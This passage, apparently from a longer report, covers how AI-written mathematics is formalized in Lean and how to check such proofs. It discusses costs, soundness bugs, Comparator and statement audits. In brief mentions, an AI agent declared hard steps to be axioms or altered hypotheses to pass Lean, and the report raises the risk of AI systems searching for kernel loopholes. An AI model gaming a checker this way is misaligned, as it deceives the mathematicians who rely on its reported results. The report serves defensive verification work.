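| March run with the expected savings | $400–$1,300 | Textbook material that Mathlib already prepares for |
| Theo at list prices | About $2,000 on average, for papers of various lengths | Main theorems, with some cited results assumed |
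| March run | $4,000 | Textbook material that Mathlib already prepares for |
| March run without the caching discount | $17,200 | The same |
| Fermat run | About $160,000 | The proof and all its missing background |

Better models should reduce all of these figures. Meta's March run used about 4,300 output tokens per line of finished code, and the Fermat run used about 570, not counting boilerplate that software generated automatically. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because the Fermat code contains many copied passages. Even so, a price from March 2026 is probably a poor guide to what a laboratory would pay by the end of the year.

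The table doesn't include the experts' time. An eight-hour statement audit at $100 an hour would cost $800, several times the estimated computing cost of formalizing an average optimization paper. As autoformalization gets cheaper, the audit will make up a larger share of the total cost.

### Fields that still lack definitions

Rammal and colleagues report that Mathlib covers algebra and category theory well but has large gaps in differential geometry, which studies curved spaces, and in partial differential equations, which describe things like heat and fluid flow. They conclude that most current research needs a prohibitive amount of preparation before anyone can formalize it. Auguste Poiroux, who helped found Math, Inc., told Scientific American that in many areas the building blocks are still missing.

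AI agents can write these building blocks, but not always well. Meta's agents often gave up when a target needed a lot of new background, such as the theory of differential forms on manifolds, and reported that the task was too difficult. Three months later, the Fermat run successfully built several missing theories it needed about elliptic curves and modular forms, with a stronger model and a better way of organizing the work.

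The team also left out proofs about algorithms. Several of Theo's papers present an efficient algorithm, and a full formalization would have to prove that it gives the right answer and bound its running time. For a 2010 paper on separating data from a mixture of two bell curves, the team formalized the theorem that six averages of the data determine the two curves, but not the algorithm for finding the curves, which was the paper's main contribution.

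Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the shared background of modern research fills between 1,000 and 10,000 textbooks. At $100,000 per textbook, formalizing it would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, or a tenth of that with the largest savings they expect. Research organizations could afford this, and they would pay only once. Afterwards, the cost of formalizing a new paper should depend mainly on its length and difficulty.

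Meta's system formalized each of the 26 textbooks separately, so two books may define the same object in different ways and not fit together. This happened even within the combinatorics book, where agents defined one simple kind of object three times. They later moved two of the versions to a shared definition. The third already had about 8,000 lines of code built on it, so they left it in place and proved that it was equivalent.

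### Keeping the code usable

Anyone who keeps the versions of Lean and Mathlib that a finished proof was written for can check it again years later. But Lean and Mathlib change often, so a mathematician who wants to combine an old proof with newer results has to update it.

About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the code with the Imperial project's, and published the answers. Claude reported that one upgrade, from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 with the matching Mathlib, had changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%), and that 5,672 of those needed individual repair. Agents can do much of the repair, but somebody has to keep paying for it. Compiling the whole proof from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

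People who change Mathlib also update any code in it that their changes break. The Fermat code would not qualify for inclusion. Claude found that more than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, about a fifth of all lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The published version also has no comments.

A tidier version would still be of limited use to other mathematicians. The agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires, while Mathlib's maintainers want each theorem once, in its general form. Someone working on a different number theory paper might not find the version they need in the 13 million lines, so the run reduces the work of formalizing the next paper by less than its size suggests.

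One option is to keep AI-written code in a separate library. Buzzard (2026) raised this possibility in February, six months before the Fermat run, in *sloplib*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum. He needed many facts about elliptic curves that people were formalizing only slowly, and he would accept poorly written proofs ten times the usual length. He had the impression that most of Mathlib's maintainers were horrified at the idea of letting AI write Mathlib itself.

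Claude's assessment suggests that people could rewrite the most useful parts for Mathlib, using the AI-written files as a reference. Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, and it already had more than 2,600 open proposed changes by mid-2026.

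## Confirming that the proof code passes an honest check

When a company announces that Lean has checked a theorem, it usually publishes the code repository containing the proof, so anyone can download it and repeat the check. Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. In The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, they class every unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious. This is a precaution, since an AI system that makes thousands of attempts to get a proof accepted may come across a loophole.

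Kevin Buzzard proposed a similar set of tests in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). When he published it on November 12, many of the roughly 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October had not yet gone through all the tests. He had no reason to think that any of them would fail.

### Build the project in isolation

The user starts by compiling the project from its source code. This can be dangerous, because tactics are programs and Lean runs them during compilation. A malicious tactic could delete files, or alter the Lean installation so that no later check on that machine could be trusted. The user should therefore compile the project in a sandbox, a restricted environment that cuts a program off from the rest of the computer.

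Buzzard checked that the code compiled when Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled there. Although Anthropic supplied the machine, anyone with the money can rent a similar one and repeat the check.

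A build without errors or warnings rules out an unfinished proof of the theorem itself, as well as honest bugs in tactics. It is weaker evidence about the files that the theorem imports, because Lean's editor puts blue check marks beside a theorem even if it depends on an unproved lemma in another file. At this stage, the user is still trusting whoever wrote those files.

### Look for placeholders and extra axioms

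The user can search the text for `sorry` in seconds, and can also search for the debugging option that turns off the kernel's check. Neither search is conclusive. `sorry` may appear only in a comment, and a tactic can insert a placeholder without the word being in the file.

The command `#print axioms` is more reliable because it follows the theorem's dependencies through every imported file and lists the axioms they use. A gap in the proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`. The list should contain no axioms except the three standard ones, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`.

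Lean's list of axioms doesn't have to match the one in a paper exactly. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two of the three standard axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists all three. The file was the same, but Lean's developers had changed a part of its library that the proof used.

One common extra axiom comes from native evaluation, in which compiled code does a long calculation and the kernel accepts the answer without repeating it. This saves time, but the user must then trust Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel. In September, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this risk in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. While testing an AI code-review tool with GPT-5.6, its researchers found a text-handling function whose compiled version could give a different answer from its logical definition.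 That mismatch creates a contradiction, which can be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The blue check marks appeared beside this false proof, but the axiom list had a fourth entry. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the unsafe memory use about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. The first test version of 4.34.0 included both changes.

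A clean axiom list rules out gaps and added assumptions, as long as the project hasn't tampered with Lean itself. A malicious project can store a theorem without sending its proof to the kernel. The tool lean4checker detects this by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel, although a carefully corrupted file could still pass. A project can also redefine Lean's syntax so a line that looks like a familiar theorem means something else.

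### Run Comparator against a separate statement file

Comparator is a tool that the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, originally built for AI mathematics competitions. The user, or somebody the user trusts, writes a short file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The project has to provide the same theorem with a real proof. Comparator then works through these steps:

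1. It builds the statement file and the project in a sandbox.
2. It exports both as plain data, which can't run any code.
3. It checks that the theorem, and every definition used to state it, is identical in the two exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has allowed.
5. It replays the exported proof through the kernel.

Comparator compares the statements that Lean built, not the text of the source files, so redefined syntax is no longer a danger. If the statement file had the right hypothesis, Comparator would also catch an AI agent that declared the hard steps to be axioms or changed a hypothesis, as happened in Tan and Syrgkanis's automated research system.

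Lean's *Comparator* sets out the conditions for this guarantee. The easiest to overlook is that the user must not have compiled the project on the same machine before, because malicious code could have altered the statement file. Anyone who has already compiled the project to look at its axioms should therefore run Comparator on a clean machine. The user still has to trust the sandbox, Comparator, the kernel and the statement file. Checking that the statement file matches the paper requires a statement audit.

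Problems that leave the answer open need extra care. Suppose the statement file requires a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and its author expects "true" or "false". A project can supply the Riemann hypothesis as the answer and prove in one line that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator will accept this, so the developers say that somebody must always check such answers separately.

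AI systems have satisfied Lean without proving the intended result, as in Tan and Syrgkanis's two cases. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) also gives several examples of AI translations that compile but do not match the original statement or proof. However, Joachim Breitner, a developer at the Lean FRO, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

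### The soundness bugs of 2026

A soundness bug allows a proof assistant to accept a proof of a false statement. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and it passed both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

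The proof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists all earlier versions of Lean 4 as affected, along with the first test version of 4.33.0.

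A proof that exploited this bug could get past Comparator if Comparator used only the official kernel. Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. The nanoda bug had been fixed about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

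Other people were using AI to find bugs around the same time. Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one, which the developers fixed in *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's models to find several more, and the fixes are in *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

| Found by | Location of the bug | First fixed version | What would have caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
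| Hulin | Kernel | 4.32.1 (July 22) | Comparator |
| Kumar | Kernel | 4.32.2 (July 28) | Up-to-date nanoda |
| Selsam, three bugs | Kernel and module system | 4.33.0 (August 10) | Nanoda for all three, Comparator alone for two |
| Selsam, three more bugs | Two in the kernel, one in memory management | 4.34.0 (September 14) | Nanoda for two, probably another kernel, lean4lean, for the third |
| Trail of Bits | Compiled version of a text function | 4.34.0, first test version | The axiom list |

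Neither de Moura's postmortem nor the release notes mention a published theorem that these bugs invalidated. That is not surprising, because the kernel bugs needed deliberately constructed input, and an ordinary proof would have been very unlikely to trigger one by accident.

### Recheck with a second kernel

Comparator can run nanoda in addition to the official kernel. Since version 4.35, Lean has also included a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a whole project with four additional kernels and a hardened build of the official one. A user who runs it no longer has to rely on a single program being free of mistakes. However, all the kernels implement the same logic, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that the user still has to trust that logic.

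Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that checking proofs with a second kernel is worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares it to towing a spare car everywhere that doesn't start either when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Isabelle does not need to store proofs for another program to check, because its design allows only the kernel to create theorems.

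Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the bugs in Selsam's first batch. Those bugs came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right about mistakes in ordinary proofs. But the threat from AI-written code is closer to a deliberate search. De Moura also argues that an attacker who can alter files or memory could bypass protections inside the main program, but that a separate program on a clean machine can check a stored proof.

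A second kernel helps least when both kernels have exploitable bugs. Kumar's proof needed an outdated copy of nanoda, but the September release notes describe a false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted. Suppose the official kernel accepts one invalid proof in 10,000, and nanoda accepts one in 100 of those, so that one in a million passes both. That figure is reasonable for accidental errors, but too optimistic if an AI system can keep searching until it finds an invalid proof that both accept.

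### What a verified checker adds

A verified checker comes with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Mario Carneiro has been working towards one for several years. *Lean4Lean* describes his kernel, which is written in Lean and can check all of Mathlib, and reports that the work had already exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel. The verification did not yet cover the kind of type definition involved in Kumar's bug, and lean4lean had the same bug.

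Breitner and Claude completed con-leche, a verified checker, in 2026. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof shows everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so all of it can be interpreted consistently as statements about sets. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche can't accept one if the set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz proof, without slowing checks. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and Lean users turned to it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

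Some doubt remains because the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have hidden a mistake. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler, which nobody has verified. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages for the same false proof to pass both checkers. A more practical limit is that, according to De Moura, the present way of exporting proofs to other kernels won't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

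In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two specialists in formal methods, Max and Thomas, describe their $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof passes Comparator and withstands at least 48 hours of scrutiny from experienced Lean programmers. The proof may rely on a bug in Lean or prove a subtly wrong statement. Thomas expects more soundness bugs and more attempts to cheat, but thinks experts would notice them in time. For example, anyone who rewrote the faulty definition in Kumar's proof as ordinary source code would get an error.

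The value of an extra kernel depends on whether somebody has audited the statement. Suppose again that 1% of wrong claims get through with mismatched statements, and that another 0.01% get through because a kernel bug allows invalid proofs. A second kernel that catches 99% of those invalid proofs only reduces the total from 1.01% to 1.0001%. If a careful audit has already removed the mismatched statements, the same kernel reduces the remaining error rate by a factor of 100.

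## Confirming that the code states the same theorem as the paper

Here is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, adapted from Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project post on Lean claims:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The code compiles, but the statement is false. Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero, so x, y and z can all be 0. If n is 3, both sides then equal 0. The statement should require x, y and z to be positive.

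No valid proof of this statement exists, so someone would probably notice the mistake when every attempt to prove it failed. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author had required positive numbers but also restricted n to multiples of 4, the code would state only a case that Fermat could prove, and the kernel would accept the proof under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`.

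A statement audit looks for both kinds of mistake. The auditor traces every term in the formal statement back to its definition, usually stopping at definitions from Mathlib, and compares the result with the theorem in the paper.

### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi sort mismatches into six kinds. Their examples come from Flyspeck, the project in which Thomas Hales's team formalized the Kepler conjecture, and from the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026.

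Quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is", can be in the wrong order. Hales showed that the density of a sphere packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where π/√18 is about 74% and c is a constant. In 2017 a mathematician named Scharf pointed out that c depends on the packing in this result, whereas the intended statement needs one c for all packings. Both versions imply that any given packing's density is at most π/√18 in the limit as the ball grows. But only the intended version gives one bound, for a ball of a given size, on how far any packing's density can exceed π/√18.

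An author may also prove a substitute that is easier to state in code. The Flyspeck team, for example, proved a result about finite containers, with an error term that becomes negligible as the container grows, rather than defining density as a limit. Hales was open about this, and the method is legitimate, but someone has to check outside the proof assistant that the usual statement follows from the substitute.

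The most common problem in the August release is local definitions, where authors write their own version of a standard notion instead of importing one that many people have already examined. A wrong local definition can change a theorem's meaning while the line stating it still looks correct, as in the earlier example of an author who defined primes as odd numbers.

The code can cover a narrower range of cases than the paper's theorem. Lean sorts types into levels called universes. One of OpenAI's definitions concerns the ways a group can act on Hilbert spaces, which generalize ordinary space to any number of dimensions, but it includes only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi do not call this a defect, since it may make no difference, but an expert has to decide whether it does.

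Theorems about computation also depend on how the code represents computers. One August result concerns the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. Its statement includes local definitions of Turing machines and of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Small choices in such definitions matter because, for example, if the length of an input number were its value instead of its number of digits, trial division would count as an efficient way to factor it.

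In the remaining kind, the statement includes the right condition, but people doubt whether the code's proof of that condition applies to the objects the paper is about. Kallel and El Louadi put the dispute over the Connes rigidity conjecture in this category.

### The August statements

OpenAI kept the August statements in separate files from the proofs. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so an auditor has to read only about 0.26% of the code.

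The 12 statement files contain 218 local definitions for 38 theorems. The file on spherical codes, which are arrangements of points on a sphere, has 60 definitions for four theorems, while two other files have only three definitions each. Kallel and El Louadi complain that the files import all of Mathlib but don't use its definitions of the main notions. Some of the 218 may have been unavoidable, since Mathlib lacks much of what recent research needs. They also vary in size, and a one-line abbreviation counts the same as a definition of a Turing machine. Even so, an auditor has to compare each definition with the standard meaning of the term.

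OpenAI's records label the whole development "agent-reviewed". A human expert may also have read the statements, but OpenAI recorded no such review.

### The Connes dispute

The Connes rigidity conjecture is that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built from them, the group von Neumann algebra. A counterexample would be two different groups of this kind with the same algebra, and OpenAI announced one. Among other conditions, the groups must satisfy the infinite conjugacy class condition, which requires every element g except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹.

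Within a day, a critique appeared whose author claimed to have traced the entire Lean development and found that OpenAI's groups fail this condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique seemed machine-generated, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Some people tried to settle the matter by asking language models.

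The dispute was unresolved when Kallel and El Louadi last checked, on August 28. They knew of no qualified specialist who had publicly explained what the 223-line statement means. By then, two other laboratories had produced their own machine-generated counterexamples. These make it more likely that the conjecture is false, but they are not evidence that OpenAI's formal statement is faithful.

Lean's acceptance of the proof narrows the dispute. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the groups in the code must satisfy it unless there is a relevant kernel bug. The critic could still be right about the groups in the written paper, but any pair of suitable groups disproves the conjecture. If the formal statement is only that such a pair exists, an auditor can ignore how the code constructs the groups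 and concentrate on the statement's 22 local definitions. Kallel and El Louadi think an auditor would have to check more than the statement in this case, which seems too pessimistic.

They contrast the dispute with an earlier OpenAI result, a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, announced in May. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, which suggests that they had seen the original in advance. Other mathematicians accepted the result within weeks. OpenAI could have recruited specialists to read the August statements too.

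### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said that it was including Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and would add more. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted them four days later, and Buzzard gave other figures in November:

| Source | What was counted | Figure |
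|---|---|---|
| Leech and colleagues, October 10 | Problems with a complete Lean proof | 42% of 372, or about 156 |
| Xena Project, November 12 | Papers with some Lean code | About 45% of 722, or about 325 |
| Xena Project, November 12 | Theorems with Lean code | 290 |

The figures differ partly because one problem can have several papers, and some papers have code for only part of their argument. Quanta Magazine's lower figure of about a third may leave out papers whose main result has no formal proof. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

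One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon commenter, believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a proposed link between topology and algebra, has the same problem. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code proved every paper's main theorem. He has the impression that the company published before some formalizations were complete.

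Comparator can't detect this mismatch if the statement file it receives also states the corollary. An auditor can often find it quickly by comparing the main theorem in the code with the one in the paper's introduction, but checking the definitions takes longer. According to Leech and colleagues, as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Some statements should be easy to audit. In one of the most important October results, OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for manipulation.

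OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release, the repository had included a warning that some results without formalizations "could have issues". But the withdrawals are only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, because all three resulted from a single error and more than half of the papers in the release had no Lean code.

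### A statement that rests on thousands of lines

Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups is much harder to audit. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formalization has about 43.1 million lines and took 24 days. The theorem takes only a few lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard estimates that around 5,600 of these contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. They include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Most of these groups are not yet in Mathlib.

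If an expert needed eight hours to audit the 223 lines of the Connes statement, 5,600 lines would take about 200 hours at the same pace. Experts told Quanta Magazine they were satisfied with Axiom's work, but as of November 12, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If Axiom's agents had left out a sporadic group or defined one wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete. The theorem would then be false, like the miswritten version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the agents could not have proved it. This reasoning doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem weaker. For example, the definition of one of the infinite families might include groups that don't belong there. The theorem would then be easier to prove, and the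 kernel would still accept the proof.

For some open problems, writing the formal statement is itself a large project. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

### Whether a machine could do the audit

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine check can replace the auditor. They adapt James Fetzer's 1988 argument about computer programs. A proof can show that a program meets a formal specification, because both are formal objects. It can't show what a physical computer will do when it runs the program, because the computer is not a formal object. Kallel and El Louadi apply the same reasoning to mathematics, where a proof can't show that the code states the informal theorem, because the informal theorem is not a formal object either.

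A machine cannot by itself check that a formal statement S means the same as a question Q in a paper, because it can compare S only with another formal statement. Somebody first has to translate Q into a formal statement S′. Even if the machine then proves that S and S′ are equivalent, somebody still has to judge whether S′ means the same as Q, and the same would be true of any further translation.

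This is a convincing argument against a kernel for faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the final judgment must be long, that experts must repeat it for every new proof, or that an AI model can't make it with a low error rate. Comparing S and S′ is still useful if two people wrote them independently, since a mistake would go unnoticed only if it occurred in both translations. Two copies of the same AI model provide less protection because they may misread a sentence in the same way.

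Back-translation is another way to make the judgment easier. An AI model turns the formal statement into ordinary language, and a mathematician compares this with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation may itself be unfaithful, so someone still has to check a translation. A model given the name `FermatsLastTheorem` might write out the famous theorem and miss the zeros. Renaming the definitions first and withholding the paper from the model would reduce this risk. Back-translation could still save a lot of effort, because many more mathematicians can read a sentence about von Neumann algebras in English than in Lean.

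Tests on known cases catch some of the remaining mistakes. Substituting zeros exposes the miswritten Fermat statement. For a sporadic group, one can compute the number of elements from the Lean definition and compare it with the published value, which is 7,920 for the smallest such group. As with Theo's tests of new definitions, passing does not prove that the code is correct.

Experts can also audit a statement once and reuse it. In *Lean Eval*, a public benchmark, mathematicians write trusted problem statements, and Comparator checks every submission against them. Contributors are asked for problems that they can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, and reviewers examine each new definition carefully. Mathematicians experienced in Lean also wrote and audited the 341 target statements used to test AI systems in *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026). Shared collections can still contain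 mistakes, so Google DeepMind invites the public to report and correct them in *Formal Conjectures*, its library of open problems in Lean.

Reusing audited statements is the best reply to the worry about audit capacity, at least for famous problems. One audited statement of the Connes conjecture would serve for OpenAI's counterexample, and for the other two if their creators formalized them. The audit could take place years before anyone had a proof. The statement would still need occasional maintenance, since Mathlib's definitions can change. *Lean Eval* tests that its statements compile on two versions of Lean, but not that they mean the same on both. Reuse helps less with results that nobody had asked for, because their statements and definitions may be new.

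Software can help with the audit. The Chinese news report *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (新智元, 2026) describes HumanLean, a tool that uses AI to trace the theorems and assumptions a proof relies on and to point out differences between the code and the text. Martin Vechev's team at ETH Zurich developed it after researchers found mismatches in OpenAI's October release. The time such a tool saves depends on how many mismatches it misses, because an auditor who can't trust a clean report still has to read everything.

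Mathematicians who don't read Lean have to trust somebody else's audit. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, encourages mathematicians to learn to read formal statements even if AI writes all their code. Someone who formalizes their own paper is well placed to audit it because they know what they meant, but nobody has that knowledge of a paper written entirely by AI.

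### When only the written proof differs

Even when the code states the same theorem as the paper, the written proof can be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version that compiled. The model used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so Lean accepted a valid proof of the claim although the written proof was still wrong.

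The code can depart from the paper's argument because an AI system usually keeps revising it until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't check whether the code follows the original reasoning. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and OpenAI published it both as a paper and as Lean code. In one lemma, the paper solves an equation by splitting a function F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. Solving the equation can multiply a wave's size by about 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of the pair, and each bounded derivative of F divides the size by the same factor. Four derivatives therefore leave terms of size about 1/(1 + |k|)³,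 which have a finite sum over all pairs. The paper uses four extra derivatives for this, but the Lean version uses five.

The Lean lemma is weaker than the paper's because it requires a bound on one more derivative. But F is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order, and the rest of the formal proof works with the weaker lemma.

A larger difference is in the proof that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean code uses another method, so its bound also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place, which makes the two bounds hard to compare.

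Neither difference leaves a gap in the formal proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that Lean has not checked the written proof, so it needs the same refereeing as any other. This matters to a mathematician who wants to understand the argument or to cite the lemma with four derivatives in another paper. Someone who only needs the final theorem can rely on the code if it states that theorem faithfully. If it does not, as with the code for Lech's conjecture, Lean has not verified the announced theorem.

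The same paper shows that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, a standard example of a problem that no algorithm can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator. But the result concerns the hardest possible texts, which human readers presumably couldn't resolve either, and it doesn't measure how often AI systems misread ordinary papers. The audit of 20 optimization papers, which found mismatches in about 4% of items, is better evidence of that.

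### Papers marked as refuted

In December 2026, Google DeepMind published Formal Papers, a collection of nearly 240,000 Lean files that Gemini 4 translated from about 28,000 papers, mostly recent ones from arXiv. 新智元 reports that the records for 1,109 papers list key results as "refuted". When Gemini could not prove a formal statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample, and Lean checked the result.

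One such paper concerns Bayesian learning, a way of updating estimates as data arrive. Some of its theorems assumed that a loss function, which measures a model's error, always reaches a minimum. Gemini found a function that approaches zero without reaching it, then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. In a 2026 paper on quantum computing, Gemini recorded four possible discrepancies, but its corrections didn't change the algorithm or its running time.

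A valid counterexample shows only that the formal statement is false. If Gemini had translated Fermat's Last Theorem the way Buzzard warns about, it could have refuted the formal statement with three zeros, and the kernel would have accepted the refutation. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* carries a notice that the faithfulness of its statements is experimental and requires human verification. Its instructions also warn that a recorded mismatch does not mean the original paper is wrong.

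The 1,109 papers are about 4% of the collection, close to the share of mismatched items in the optimization papers. Mistranslation could therefore account for many of the marks, although not every mistranslated statement is false. Other marks may reflect harmless slips, such as statements that are false as written but clear in intent, which were common in Gehrunger's counterexample study.

An expert can often tell whether the code states the paper's theorem faster when the result was refuted than when it was proved, by looking at the counterexample and asking whether the paper's authors meant to exclude it. The authors could answer this fastest, but the project's records list the papers as "agent-reviewed" and their authors as "not-contacted".

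## Testing empirical claims on data nobody has seen

Lean can't check whether a program predicts the shapes of proteins accurately, because the answer depends on real proteins. Claims like this need a blind test, in which people commit to their predictions before they can see the right answers. A well-run test has four steps:

1. The organizers fix the question and the scoring measure. If they want a verdict as well as a number, they also set a passing mark.
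2. They collect predictions before anyone knows the answers, or while they are keeping the answers secret.
3. They run a program that scores every prediction against the answers.
4. They publish all the answers, predictions and scores, including the poor ones.

If the organizers don't choose the scoring measure in advance, entrants can argue afterwards for whichever measure makes their results look best. If the organizers don't publish everything, an entrant can try many times and report only the best result.

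### How CASP tests protein predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and measuring that shape takes laboratory work. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested programs that predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. Laboratories tell the organizers about structures they expect to determine soon. The organizers publish the sequences, and research groups submit predicted structures. In the 2026 round, CASP17, this stage was scheduled from late April to the end of August.

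CASP's call for targets requires laboratories that supply a target to keep the measured structure out of papers, talks and public databases until the predictions are submitted. Independent assessors then evaluate the predictions, and may not compete in the part of the experiment they assess.

One of the main scoring measures, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the largest share of amino acids it can match to within 1 ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre. It repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four percentages. A prediction that matches 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of the amino acids at these distances scores 83.75. Because the measure uses several distances, one badly placed section doesn't ruin the score of an otherwise accurate structure.

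CASP's assessors apply the previous round's criteria where they can, but they may add new measures, so not all of the scoring is fixed in advance.

CASP's best-known result came in 2020, when Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold2. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median score of the best prediction for each target exceeded 90. CASP co-founder John Moult called the improvement "just astonishing" in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*. The blind design made the result hard to dismiss, because AlphaFold2 could not have memorized unpublished structures.

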